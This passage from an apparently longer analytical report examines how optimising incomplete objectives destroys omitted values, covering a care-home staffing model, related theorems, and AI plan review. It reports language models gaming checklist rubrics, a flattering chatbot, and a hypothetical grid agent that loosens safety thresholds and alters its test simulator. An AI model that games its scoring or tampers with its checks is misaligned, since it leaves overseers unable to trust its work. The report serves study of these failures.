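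| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for a crucial detail the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
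| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

No company did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, 25.1 per cent. Anthropic's score on social boundaries also fell, from about 90 per cent for its Claude 3.5 models to 12.7 per cent for the later Claude Sonnet 4. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, disempowerment potential rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Sonnet 4 came out. That rise is consistent with Sonnet 4's lower score, but the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause, since the people leaving ratings may also have changed.

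The scores depend on a disputed idea of what autonomy requires. In the tests on important decisions, the user asks the model to choose and gives reasons for wanting it to. Sturgeon and colleagues score a reply higher if it hands the decision back. But an adult who has thought about a job for months may have freely decided to ask for a verdict, and refusing to give one isn't obviously more respectful. Sharma and colleagues argue that deferring to someone harms people only if it leads them away from the truth or their own values. A model could therefore lose marks on the benchmark for a reply that Sharma and colleagues would accept.

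People disagreed about the scores as well. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 online workers mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, while each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers take this as support for using o3 as a marker, and suspect that some workers lacked time or knowledge. The workers may also have had different ideas of agency, in which case the average hides a disagreement that more marking won't settle.

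The benchmark still helps developers notice changes they might otherwise miss, such as the drop in social boundaries. But it includes no long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged after a teenage user's death that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes weakened in those. All the messages are in English, and none came from a real user.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximise the scores. Under the marking scheme for clarifying questions, for example, a model loses four of its ten points if it asks about something other than the most important missing detail. A company could therefore train its model to ask a pointless question in every reply and still score as many as six, more than twice the average.

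## What optimisation does to a value left out of the objective

Sturgeon and colleagues warned developers against maximising scores on their benchmark, and the same warning applies to any score that leaves something out. In most of the earlier cases the neglect was careless. Managers of English care homes kept families out because it seemed safe, but nobody searched thousands of possible routines for the one with the fewest infections. An AI planner maximising a number does search this way, and it tends to choose a plan that sacrifices whatever the number omits.

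### A hundred staff hours

Suppose a care home has 100 staff hours a week to divide. Staff spend *x* hours on tasks that inspectors count, such as cleaning, and *y* hours talking with residents, which nobody counts. The true value of the week is

ln *x* + ln *y*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula gives both activities diminishing returns. Doubling the hours of conversation adds 0.69 whether they go from 5 to 10 or from 40 to 80. The home starts with 20 counted hours, 30 hours of conversation and 50 hours unused. Conversation can't fall below one hour, because staff always greet people in passing. The managers ask an AI planner to make *x* as large as possible.

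| Counted hours (the score) | Hours of conversation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 6.40 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.65 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 95 | 5 | 6.16 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

The planner fills the unused hours first, which takes no time from conversation and brings the home close to the best possible value of 7.82, reached at 50 hours of each. After that, every extra counted hour means one less hour of conversation. Once *x* passes about 93.6, residents are worse off than at the start. The final week is about as bad for them as one in which the home had left *x* at 20 and cut conversation from 30 hours to 5, although a manager who saw only the score would have seen it rise throughout.

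The same faulty objective does more damage when the planner searches more rotas. Suppose it draws rotas at random from those that use all 100 hours, with *x* anywhere from 1 to 99, and keeps the one with the highest *x*. If it draws 3 rotas, the winner has about 75 counted hours on average, and a rota with 75 is worth 7.5. With 10 draws the figures are 90 hours and 6.8, and with 100 draws they are 98 hours and 5.3.

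### The theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that this can happen with any incomplete objective under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. An AI system acting for that person gets a fixed objective that includes only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so nobody can keep raising one without eventually lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system changes the world gradually until its score on the objective is as high as the resources allow.

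Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective and score higher, so it would not have settled. This may do no harm, because the minimum might be acceptable.

The main theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete objective does harm. It requires that, for every level of true value, the possible states of the world worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When this holds, then for any incomplete objective and any level of true value, however low, the robot ends below that level if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. In the care home, a floor of one hour gives a final value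 of 4.60, and a floor of 36 seconds would give about zero.

The example, with its starting value of 6.40, shows how the proof works. Of all the possible rotas worth at least 6.40, the one with the highest score has about 93.6 counted hours and 6.4 hours of conversation. Moving a few minutes from conversation to counted tasks raises the score, and the new rota is still possible because the total hours haven't changed. The highest-scoring rota of all must therefore be worth less than 6.40, and a planner that maximises the score will choose it. The closed and bounded set guarantees that one of the rotas worth at least 6.40 has the top score among them, and the low floor guarantees that this rota still has some conversation to cut.

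The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, there is an incomplete objective that the robot could maximise without permanently lowering the true value. For example, if an hour of conversation and an hour of counted work were always worth the same, true value would be *x* + *y*, and moving hours between them would not change it. The harm in the example comes from diminishing returns, because the planner keeps adding counted work when the home already has plenty and cutting conversation when it has become scarce.

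Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a service that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the four squares at 100. If the objective includes only the first two attributes and the others can't fall below zero, the top-scoring service has about 7.1 of each included attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. An even split would give 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and in each case the service ended up worse than it began.

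### When the conditions fail

The omitted value may rise and fall with the counted one. Suppose the counted task is helping residents to wash, and each hour of washing leads to another half hour of conversation. A planner that maximises *x* then ends with about 67 hours of washing and 33 of conversation, worth 7.71. The proof no longer works, because the planner can't move hours from one to the other. But as with the light bicycles, the link can fail when reaching a high score involves new options. If two carers working in silence can wash more residents, the planner has a reason to pair them up.

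An omitted value may also use none of the shared resources. Residents' own furniture takes no staff time, so if *y* stood for the furniture, the planner could raise *x* to 100 and leave *y* at 30, for a value of 8.01. It would have no reason to remove the furniture, or to protect an armchair that got in the way of the cleaning.

A protected floor limits the loss. If the home guarantees 10 hours of conversation, the planner stops at 90 and 10, which is worth 6.80. Any floor above about 6.4 hours leaves residents better off than at the start, so the managers need only a rough idea of how much conversation matters. England's duty to allow visits is a floor of this kind. However, somebody has to know that a value exists before they can protect it. The planner will also cut conversation down to the floor, so the minimum becomes the normal amount. Hours of conversation are also an indicator, and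 a carer can meet the requirement while looking at a phone.

Finally, the search may stop early. Stopping anywhere before 93.6 counted hours leaves the home better off than it began, and 70 is the best place to stop. But the score rises at the same rate on both sides of 70, so someone has to watch *y* to know when to stop.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied the same problem with a different model, in which the objective is a message of limited length about what the designer wants. They showed that if a fixed objective depends only on outcomes, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting with no knowledge, unless the message is impractically long. Their example is an agent that runs software for an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages happen when safety equipment shuts part of the grid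 down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator that tests its code.

They also proved what they call Goldilocks' Law. However short the message, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that does better than acting without knowledge. This supports stopping early, but the proof doesn't help anyone find the right stopping point. The result about capable agents depends on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the required message would still be far too long.

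### Adding the missing value to the objective

Adding conversation to the objective can leave the problem unsolved if the formula is poor. Suppose the managers award 1 point for each counted hour and 0.9 for each hour of conversation. The planner still gains 0.1 points for every hour it moves out of conversation, so it ends with 99 counted hours and 1 hour of conversation, as it would if conversation earned no points. If conversation earns 1.1 points an hour, the planner moves almost every hour into conversation, and the home stops cleaning.

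A formula with diminishing returns does better even when the weights are wrong. If the managers use logarithms but give conversation 5 per cent of the weight instead of half, the planner ends at 95 and 5, which is worse than the start. At 10 per cent it ends at 90 and 10, worth 6.80. Any weight between about 6.4 and 93.6 per cent beats the starting value. Yankelovich was right that an arbitrary number can mislead, but here a bad guess is much better than leaving conversation out, as long as the formula doesn't let more cleaning make up for a near-total lack of conversation.

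*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this problem for objectives that include every attribute and reward more of each, but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state of the world is efficient if raising any attribute requires lowering another. If any efficient state is bad for people, some objective of this kind leads a strong enough optimiser to it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that runs a restaurant has an objective that rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction, and it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

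Cross and colleagues were partly answering a 2026 review by Neth, who argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too few kinds of objective by studying only those that leave attributes out. The new result covers more cases, but it shows only that harmful objectives exist, whereas under the earlier theorem's conditions every incomplete objective eventually does harm. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how often training would produce a harmful objective.

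### Over-optimised objectives in trained models

Experiments on language models have produced the same rise and fall. When no program can check whether an answer is right, developers often train a model against a rubric, a checklist that a second model marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical rubrics. Its scores on the rubric and on a separate test rose together until around training step 240, when the test score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The rubric score went on rising to 72 per cent, while the test score fell by about 3 points. The test score of a model trained on science rubrics fell 22 points from its peak.

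*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal in a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its score on medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that doctors had written and the researchers had kept out of training. These criteria included whether an answer clearly stated an emergency referral. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

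The researchers traced this to how the reward added up the checklist. Each item earned a fixed number of points, as each hour did in the care home's faulty formula, so a model could make up for missing the vital advice with many easy items. They checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the size of the noise.

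They then kept the checklist's wording but counted items only in groups, and only if the model satisfied every item in a group. The score on the doctors' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single requirement, with a clause that cancelled its points for faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Both scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from one group can still make up for failing another, and the models kept writing very long answers.

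These results are limited because the trained models were small and another language model did the marking. However, two models that saw the medical answers without any checklist also preferred those from the untrained version. Over-optimisation didn't harm every subject. In writing, scores on comparable criteria rose by 16 points, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws on earlier mathematical work to suggest one reason results may vary: how often the indicator is badly wrong. If large errors are rare compared with large differences in true quality, the highest-scoring options are still mostly good. As large errors become more common, more of the highest scores come from errors, so further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

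### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every unnamed attribute constant. In the care home, conversation would stay at 30 hours and the planner would stop at 70 counted hours, worth 7.65. Every gain in the score would then be a real gain. The home would not reach the best value of 7.82, because that takes more conversation than it started with. The greater difficulty is that the robot must avoid changing things that nobody has listed, and there may be a great many.

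The other remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each check, the person works out how much an extra unit of the shared resource would add if spent on each attribute, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the attribute's sensitivity, and names the attributes with the highest sensitivity. At the start, an extra hour is worth about 0.05 on counted tasks and 0.033 on conversation, so the person should name counted tasks. With 70 hours on counted tasks and 30 on conversation, an extra hour is worth 0.014 and 0.033 respectively, so the person should switch the objective to conversation.

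They prove that small enough steps of this kind improve matters, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, it could destroy hours of conversation to gain a second of cleaning, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world only slightly between checks, and must not stop the person from intervening. The person has to know how much each unnamed attribute matters and how much of it is left. In the first steps of the McNamara fallacy people may still know this, but by the third they no longer try to find out.

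Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the robot holds everything else constant and the person repeatedly names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the world converges on the best possible state. This result requires both sets of assumptions. The model also has only one person, who knows what they want. Uncertainty, irrationality and disagreement between people are left to later work.

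Developers already use rough versions of these ideas. *CARE* (2026) identifies gaps in a rubric's coverage as one cause of the problem and recommends updating the rubric during training as new forms of gaming appear. Developers can also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how hard it optimises. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

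Another way to limit optimisation is Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, proposed in 2016, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of plans instead of taking the best. With the pool of rotas above, it gives an average value of 6.17, better than the top-scoring rota's 4.60 but below the starting value. Choosing from the top half raises the average to 7.28, but so does choosing from the whole pool, so in this example the method limits the harm without getting any benefit from the score.

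### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that what happened to the care home could happen to society as a whole. Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly. Somebody who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which succeed. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people achieve easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, and harder-to-measure ones, such as preventing crime.

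Christiano thinks that for a while people will notice when an indicator goes wrong and improve it or add restrictions, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's person revises the objective. But as the systems grow more complex, he expects the corrections to become too hard for people to work out. They will hand that task to AI systems too, which also learn by trial and error against something measurable. A police force might keep complaints low by suppressing them, and the officials checking on it might rely on software trained to produce reassuring reports. He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

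Christiano's argument is a forecast without a model or data. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum where he published it, questions whether this outcome is likely enough to worry about, though its author doesn't consider any of the objections decisive. People can still correct a bad objective, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the praise in that case was obviously absurd. The high ratings from users whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed are closer to the feedback that Christiano expects to mislead the people making corrections.

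## Which goods reviewers of AI plans would most likely drop

Christiano expects people to end up relying on AI systems to check other AI systems. Some proposals for using very capable AI try to keep people in charge of the final decision. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has worked at the University of Oxford, calls his version an open agency. In it, some models draft several plans for a task, such as building a factory, and others criticise and compare them. People use these reviews to choose a plan, and separate systems carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.

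David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed a more formal version in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI services would help people build a mathematical model of the world and state their wishes in its terms. A solver would then work out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and pick one for which no alternative would make any stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Before the policy was carried out, the stakeholders would read reports on where it and the status quo would each lead, and then vote. They would be acting as reviewers, the people or panels that approve or reject a plan an AI system proposes.

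Nobody governs this way yet, and Dalrymple now calls the draft largely outdated. His ideas became a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's director, Ammann, wrote there in May 2026 that agreement on letting powerful AI act only through a mathematical gatekeeper had become less likely, and the programme has turned towards cybersecurity. She expects machines to do more of the proving, leaving people to audit the specifications and assumptions behind each proof. She still sees gathering and combining the wishes of those affected as an open problem.

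Dalrymple wanted the specification to limit the worst harms and guarantee "some baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. *Gaia Network*, a later proposal that supports the plan and would build the system in stages, quotes a summary in which the AI answers to "coarse preferences". Dalrymple kept the preferences coarse deliberately, because he meant the system as a stopgap to prevent catastrophe while people worked on something better. But he thought it might run for decades. By the theorem in the previous section, that is long enough for a strong planner to use up whatever the specification omits.

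### Approving work that nobody has followed

Software reviewers already get more code than they can check. Before a company adds new code to a product, a second developer usually reads the change and approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. The company reached that target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months of the officer's order, automated review covered more changes than human review.

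Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of these, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 per cent said it had become easier. In interviews, reviewers said they used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it. A colleague's good record means less when nobody knows how much of the code that colleague has looked at. Some changes passed their tests and were still wrong. One solved its intended problem but damaged the way users viewed their email, and the team noticed only after accepting it.

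In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent of developers said that their reviews had moved towards larger matters such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Tools that catch small faults may let reviewers give more attention to the purpose of a change. However, 47 per cent said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19 per cent said they do so less often. These answers are self-reported and come from one company, with a response rate of 9 per cent.

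Mathematicians met the same difficulty on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claims about 372 open problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician found a paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. OpenAI has since retracted or amended several of the manuscripts. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that only about 300 of the results came in a form that a computer can check, and that researchers expect people to need years to check the rest.

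A computer-checked proof is about the best indicator a reviewer could ask for, since it establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't give anyone an understanding of why. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem counts as knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and they call the release "industrial pollution". They have defended that view since 1979 and write as polemicists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much friendlier to the results, but he still wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do other things with them. A count of proved theorems doesn't measure this understanding or its further uses.

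Reviewers who can't follow a plan have little to judge it by except its predicted results and the record of the system that wrote it. They might have more to judge by in Drexler's version, where the planner must write out its plan and reviewers can reject a badly explained one. But Drexler says only that people may be able to read the plans, "with caveats". Dalrymple hoped people would fully understand the world model, though he also observed that they are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines.

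### Six warning signs

The cases in earlier sections suggest what would be missing from the predicted results. A good was easy to leave out when one or more of these held:

1. It had no accepted unit. The EPA put a price on only one of the harms from mercury, and Justice Scalia compared the cost of the rule with that price.
2. Nobody had kept a record of it. Connecticut's nursing homes had assessed their residents before the visiting ban, but the Dutch researchers who surveyed residents had no earlier figures.
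3. No other indicator fell when it was lost. As ChatGPT became more flattering, users' ratings and daily use went up.
4. It had no legal standing and no advocate. Wheelchair users had a civil rights statute and care-home residents had John's Campaign. The farmers of the Mekong Delta had neither.
5. It lay in how an outcome came about. A wheelchair user who moves onto a toilet alone and one whom a stranger has to lift end up in the same place.
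6. People adapted to losing it and stopped reporting the loss. Most of the Claude users who had taken on false beliefs still held them, and they rated those conversations above average.

The fifth sign matters most when reviewers approve plans by their predicted outcomes. Dalrymple's formal properties apply to whole sequences of events, so a specification could in principle cover how a result comes about, but someone would have to think to include it. The sixth sign weakens the usual check on the other five, which is to ask people. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people living in lasting deprivation may learn to want only what they can get.

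These signs bear on whether reviewers would notice a loss. Whether a planner would cause one depends on what it gains by doing so.

### Meaning

The philosopher Susan Wolf holds in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life has meaning when a person is actively engaged in something that they love and that is worth loving. A bored teacher does something worthwhile but doesn't love it, while someone who contentedly copies out telephone directories for forty years loves something that isn't worth loving.

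Psychologists often measure meaning with the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five concern how much meaning people feel their lives have, such as "I understand my life's meaning", and the other five concern how much they are searching for it. None concerns whether the activity that gives them this feeling is worth doing. If a volunteer sorts donated clothes every afternoon and nobody tells her that a machine re-sorts them better every night, her score will stay high.

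Income data can't replace asking people whether their lives have meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) used a Gallup survey of more than 130 countries and found that people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained part of the difference, and people in different countries may understand the question differently. Still, a reviewer who expected meaning to rise with income would have predicted the opposite of what the survey found.

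Suppose an AI system proposes to run a small town's bakery, school, ambulance and food bank, and pay everyone what they earned before. Free time doubles and the ambulance arrives sooner. The plan meets Dalrymple's baseline, since nobody's standard of living falls. But no one in the town has to do anything for anyone else, and the people who ran the food bank for twenty years have lost work they were good at.

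Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, is a partial precedent. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that unemployed villagers had far more free time and no longer had to pay to use the library, but borrowed about half as many books as before. The villagers were also much poorer, so the study can't show what losing work does to people who keep their income.

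More recently, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, said that the mathematics release seemed to have wiped out the whole research programmes of many early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware. He is not a neutral witness, because he had accused OpenAI of using his ideas in an earlier result, which the company denies. But if he is right, the number of solved problems would not reflect that loss.

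### Autonomy

Joseph Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

The best long record of autonomy comes from the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in many countries to rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they have over how their lives turn out. The ratings measure whether people feel free, but people who have been successfully manipulated still feel free, as do people with few options who have never known more. The autonomy benchmark of Sturgeon and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring chatbots' replies, but it covers only a single exchange, so a reviewer can't learn anything from it about the user's life.

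Imagine a national assistant that picks each person's school, job, medicines and pension, and lets anyone refuse. Its picks are good, so people earn more and live longer. After ten years 99 per cent of them accept every suggestion, and the planners report the figure as satisfaction. They may be right, but the figure would be the same if people had lost the knowledge or confidence to choose anything else, and the right to refuse a pension is of little use to someone who has never compared two.

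Some of this is already visible in software. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49 per cent of developers said that authors more often failed to explain or justify changes submitted under their own names, and 26 per cent said this happened less often. The authors had chosen to submit the code and were formally responsible for it, but some colleagues said in interviews that they suspected the authors hadn't read it.

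Autonomy has more legal protection than meaning. Rules on medical consent, contracts and voting all require a person's agreement, and Dalrymple's plan includes a vote. But these rules mostly protect the moment of choice, and the national assistant would comply with all of them.

### Relationships

The philosopher Niko Kolodny treats a relationship as a lasting tie between particular people, whose shared history gives them reasons to care about each other that they lack with strangers. The people are therefore not interchangeable. A volunteer's visit may be as cheerful as a daughter's, but it doesn't continue a relationship of sixty years.

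Researchers usually measure the lack of relationships. A short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Britain's Office for National Statistics recommended these questions for official surveys in 2018. Loneliness is also linked to outcomes that governments count, such as deaths. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 148 studies in 2010 and found that people with stronger social relationships had 50 per cent higher odds of surviving the study period, although illness can also cause people to lose friends.

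The three questions don't measure who provides the company. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced reported loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. That may be good news for somebody with no one else, but a planner could use it to justify moving care-home residents to cheaper buildings a hundred miles away and giving each one a companion that never tires and speaks in a daughter's voice. Costs, infections and loneliness scores would all fall, but the real daughter would visit twice a year instead of twice a week.

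She would notice, though. When one person in a relationship can't complain, the other often can, as the families behind John's Campaign did. Relationships also have some legal protection, such as England's duty to allow visits. Friends have less protection than relatives, and a resident who has outlived everyone has nobody to complain on their behalf.

### Dignity

In 1785, Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, which can be replaced by something equivalent, from persons, who have a dignity that has no equivalent. In this sense everyone has dignity and no plan can take it away, though a plan can treat people as if they lacked it. Treating people with dignity means treating them as equals in standing, giving weight to their own view of what is happening to them, and not humiliating them.

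The best-tested measure of dignity is perhaps the Patient Dignity Inventory, which Harvey Chochinov and colleagues published in 2008 for people near the end of life. Patients rate 25 sources of distress, such as feeling like a burden or not being treated with respect. The inventory misses patients who can't answer, including many with dementia, and those who have stopped expecting better. It was built for the dying, so it is of little use for prisoners or benefit claimants.

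Suppose a hospital's AI planner finds that many frail patients fall on the way to the toilet, and proposes keeping all frail patients in bed in incontinence pads. The plan reduces falls and saves nurses hours each shift, but patients who could have walked to the toilet with help now soil themselves and wait to be changed.

Something similar happened to patients at Stafford Hospital in England between 2005 and 2009, though no AI was involved. The inquiry led by Robert Francis found that managers had concentrated on waiting-time targets and finances while staff left some patients in soiled bedclothes. A campaign by relatives helped expose this, but so did a measured indicator, the hospital's high death rate, which had prompted the regulator to investigate.

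Germany's constitution declares dignity inviolable in its first article. A 2005 law let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner if it was about to kill people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because it treated the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. Reviewers who compared predicted deaths would probably have approved the law, and critics of the judgment point out that the passengers might have had only minutes to live anyway. By contrast, American agencies may consider dignity under Obama's order, but are not required to.

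The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 editorial, *Dignity Is a Useless Concept*, that appeals to dignity add nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. She is right about many cases, including the wheelchair user who wants to manage alone. A patient with advanced dementia whom staff leave uncovered in a corridor is a harder case, because the patient may have no view of the matter to override. Macklin can answer that respect for persons covers this patient too, but then the dispute is mostly about whether to use the word "dignity".

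The other complaint about dignity is that it can serve as a cover for prejudice. In 1991 a French town banned an event at which customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, onto a mattress. He fought the ban because it took away his work, and he argued that dignity lay in having a job. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995 in the name of human dignity. Officials thus used the word against the man it was supposed to protect. Had they followed Bayefsky's advice to agencies and described whose dignity the ban affected and how, they would at least have had to deal with his objection.

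### A ranking

The table applies the six warning signs to each good.

| Warning sign | Relationships | Dignity | Autonomy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unit | Loneliness scores, in part | None | None | None |
| Past record | Fairly good | Poor | Long, but only of felt freedom | Thin |
| Indicator that falls with it | Loneliness, mood, sometimes survival | Complaints, if anyone can make them | Few; fewer refusals look like success | Few |
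| Law or advocate | Families, visiting rights | Strong in some countries | Strong for formal choice | Almost none |
| Lies in how things come about | Partly | Mostly | Almost wholly | Partly |
| People adapt to the loss | Slowly | Sometimes | Readily | Often |

On this evidence, reviewers would be most likely to drop meaning, followed by autonomy, dignity and relationships. No study has found this ranking. It is an inference from a handful of cases, none of which involved people approving AI plans. It reflects how easily reviewers would drop each good, not how much each one matters.

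Reviewers would be least likely to drop relationships, because their loss shows up in existing records and usually leaves somebody who objects. Humiliation can hurt at once and other people can see it, so a loss of dignity has witnesses and sometimes reaches a court. Protecting dignity depends heavily on both, as the patients at Stafford found. Autonomy can look safe on paper when it isn't, because a planner can collect everyone's consent and still leave them unable to choose otherwise. No law protects meaning, and hardly anyone advocates for it. People lose it gradually, and may blame their own failings instead of a decision that somebody made.

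The order of the top two is the least certain part of this ranking. Autonomy fares worst on the last two signs, which are the hardest to repair, so anyone who gives those the most weight would put it first. There is also a case for ranking meaning lower, because free people with friends tend to find something worth doing, so protecting the other three goods might be enough. Marienthal is evidence against this, since many of its villagers sank into apathy despite having each other and plenty of free time, though poverty may explain that. Adding up the rows would not settle the order, because the total would need weights that nobody has, and inventing them would repeat Yankelovich's second step.

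Researchers could test the ranking by giving panels long AI-written plans, each with a serious loss of one of the four goods hidden in it, and counting how many panels notice each loss. The losses would have to be equally serious, and the researchers would have to judge that without a common unit.

### Better scales and more measurement

Psychologists have published scales for all four goods, and these help after a plan has started, provided that somebody took readings beforehand. But reviewers approve a plan before it starts, so they have to rely on predicted scores. Nobody has much data on how an unfamiliar plan would change answers on the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, so the prediction could be little better than a guess. Goodhart's law also applies once a planner is optimising a scale, because the score can improve without the good itself improving. For example, the easiest way to lower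 a loneliness score might be an AI companion that speaks in a daughter's voice.

AI may also make more things measurable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call it "an engine for expanding measurement itself", because it turns unstructured material into data. For example, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, more than any team of people could have read, looked for signs that users were losing their own judgement and provided a new indicator of autonomy.

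Catalini and colleagues nevertheless expect the gap to widen between what AI agents can do and what people have the resources to check. Agents would then satisfy "measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent", and using AI to check AI would create false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. These predictions come from an economic model and depend heavily on its assumptions. Still, the danger is familiar, since the flattering model passed both OpenAI's tests and its user trials.

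Measuring something can also damage it. A system could score a family's warmth by listening to its phone calls, but people talk differently when they know someone is listening. Posting a nurse outside the toilet door to take notes would give a hospital better data on its patients' dignity, but it would also reduce that dignity.

Catalini and colleagues also expect, more hopefully, that as machines make measurable work cheap, value will move to what stays scarce, including human connection. People may then pay more for a human carer or teacher. That would help protect relationships, but it would do less to protect the good of being needed, because nobody can buy it.

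### When people adopt the score

Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they value, but a score can change what they say. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it added too few steps to their fitness trackers, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal.

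The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of those values, and the simplified versions take over their reasoning. Value capture differs from surrogation because John and Shelley had started to want steps, even though they may have known that steps aren't the same as health or a good holiday.

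Nguyen objects that people captured in this way outsource a central part of their autonomy, the continuing work of deciding what they value. In his phrase, they buy their values "off the rack". According to the abstract for a talk he gave at Ohio State University (*Department Colloquium*), outside bodies usually design these metrics for their own purposes, such as bureaucratic management.

Reviewers who had been through this would find nothing missing from a plan that maximised the score. Surveys of the public might not help either. Residents of a town that had lived with an official wellbeing index for twenty years might ask the planner for a higher index, and the planner could truthfully report that it had given them what they wanted. This is the most complete form of the sixth warning sign, because people have changed what they want as well as what they expect.

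Scores can also help people. A man who decides he ought to walk more and buys a tracker has thought about his values and picked a tool, so Nguyen's complaint doesn't apply to him. Nguyen only guesses that John and Shelley never consciously made such a decision, and the story doesn't show how common their condition is.

### Weighing goods without a common unit

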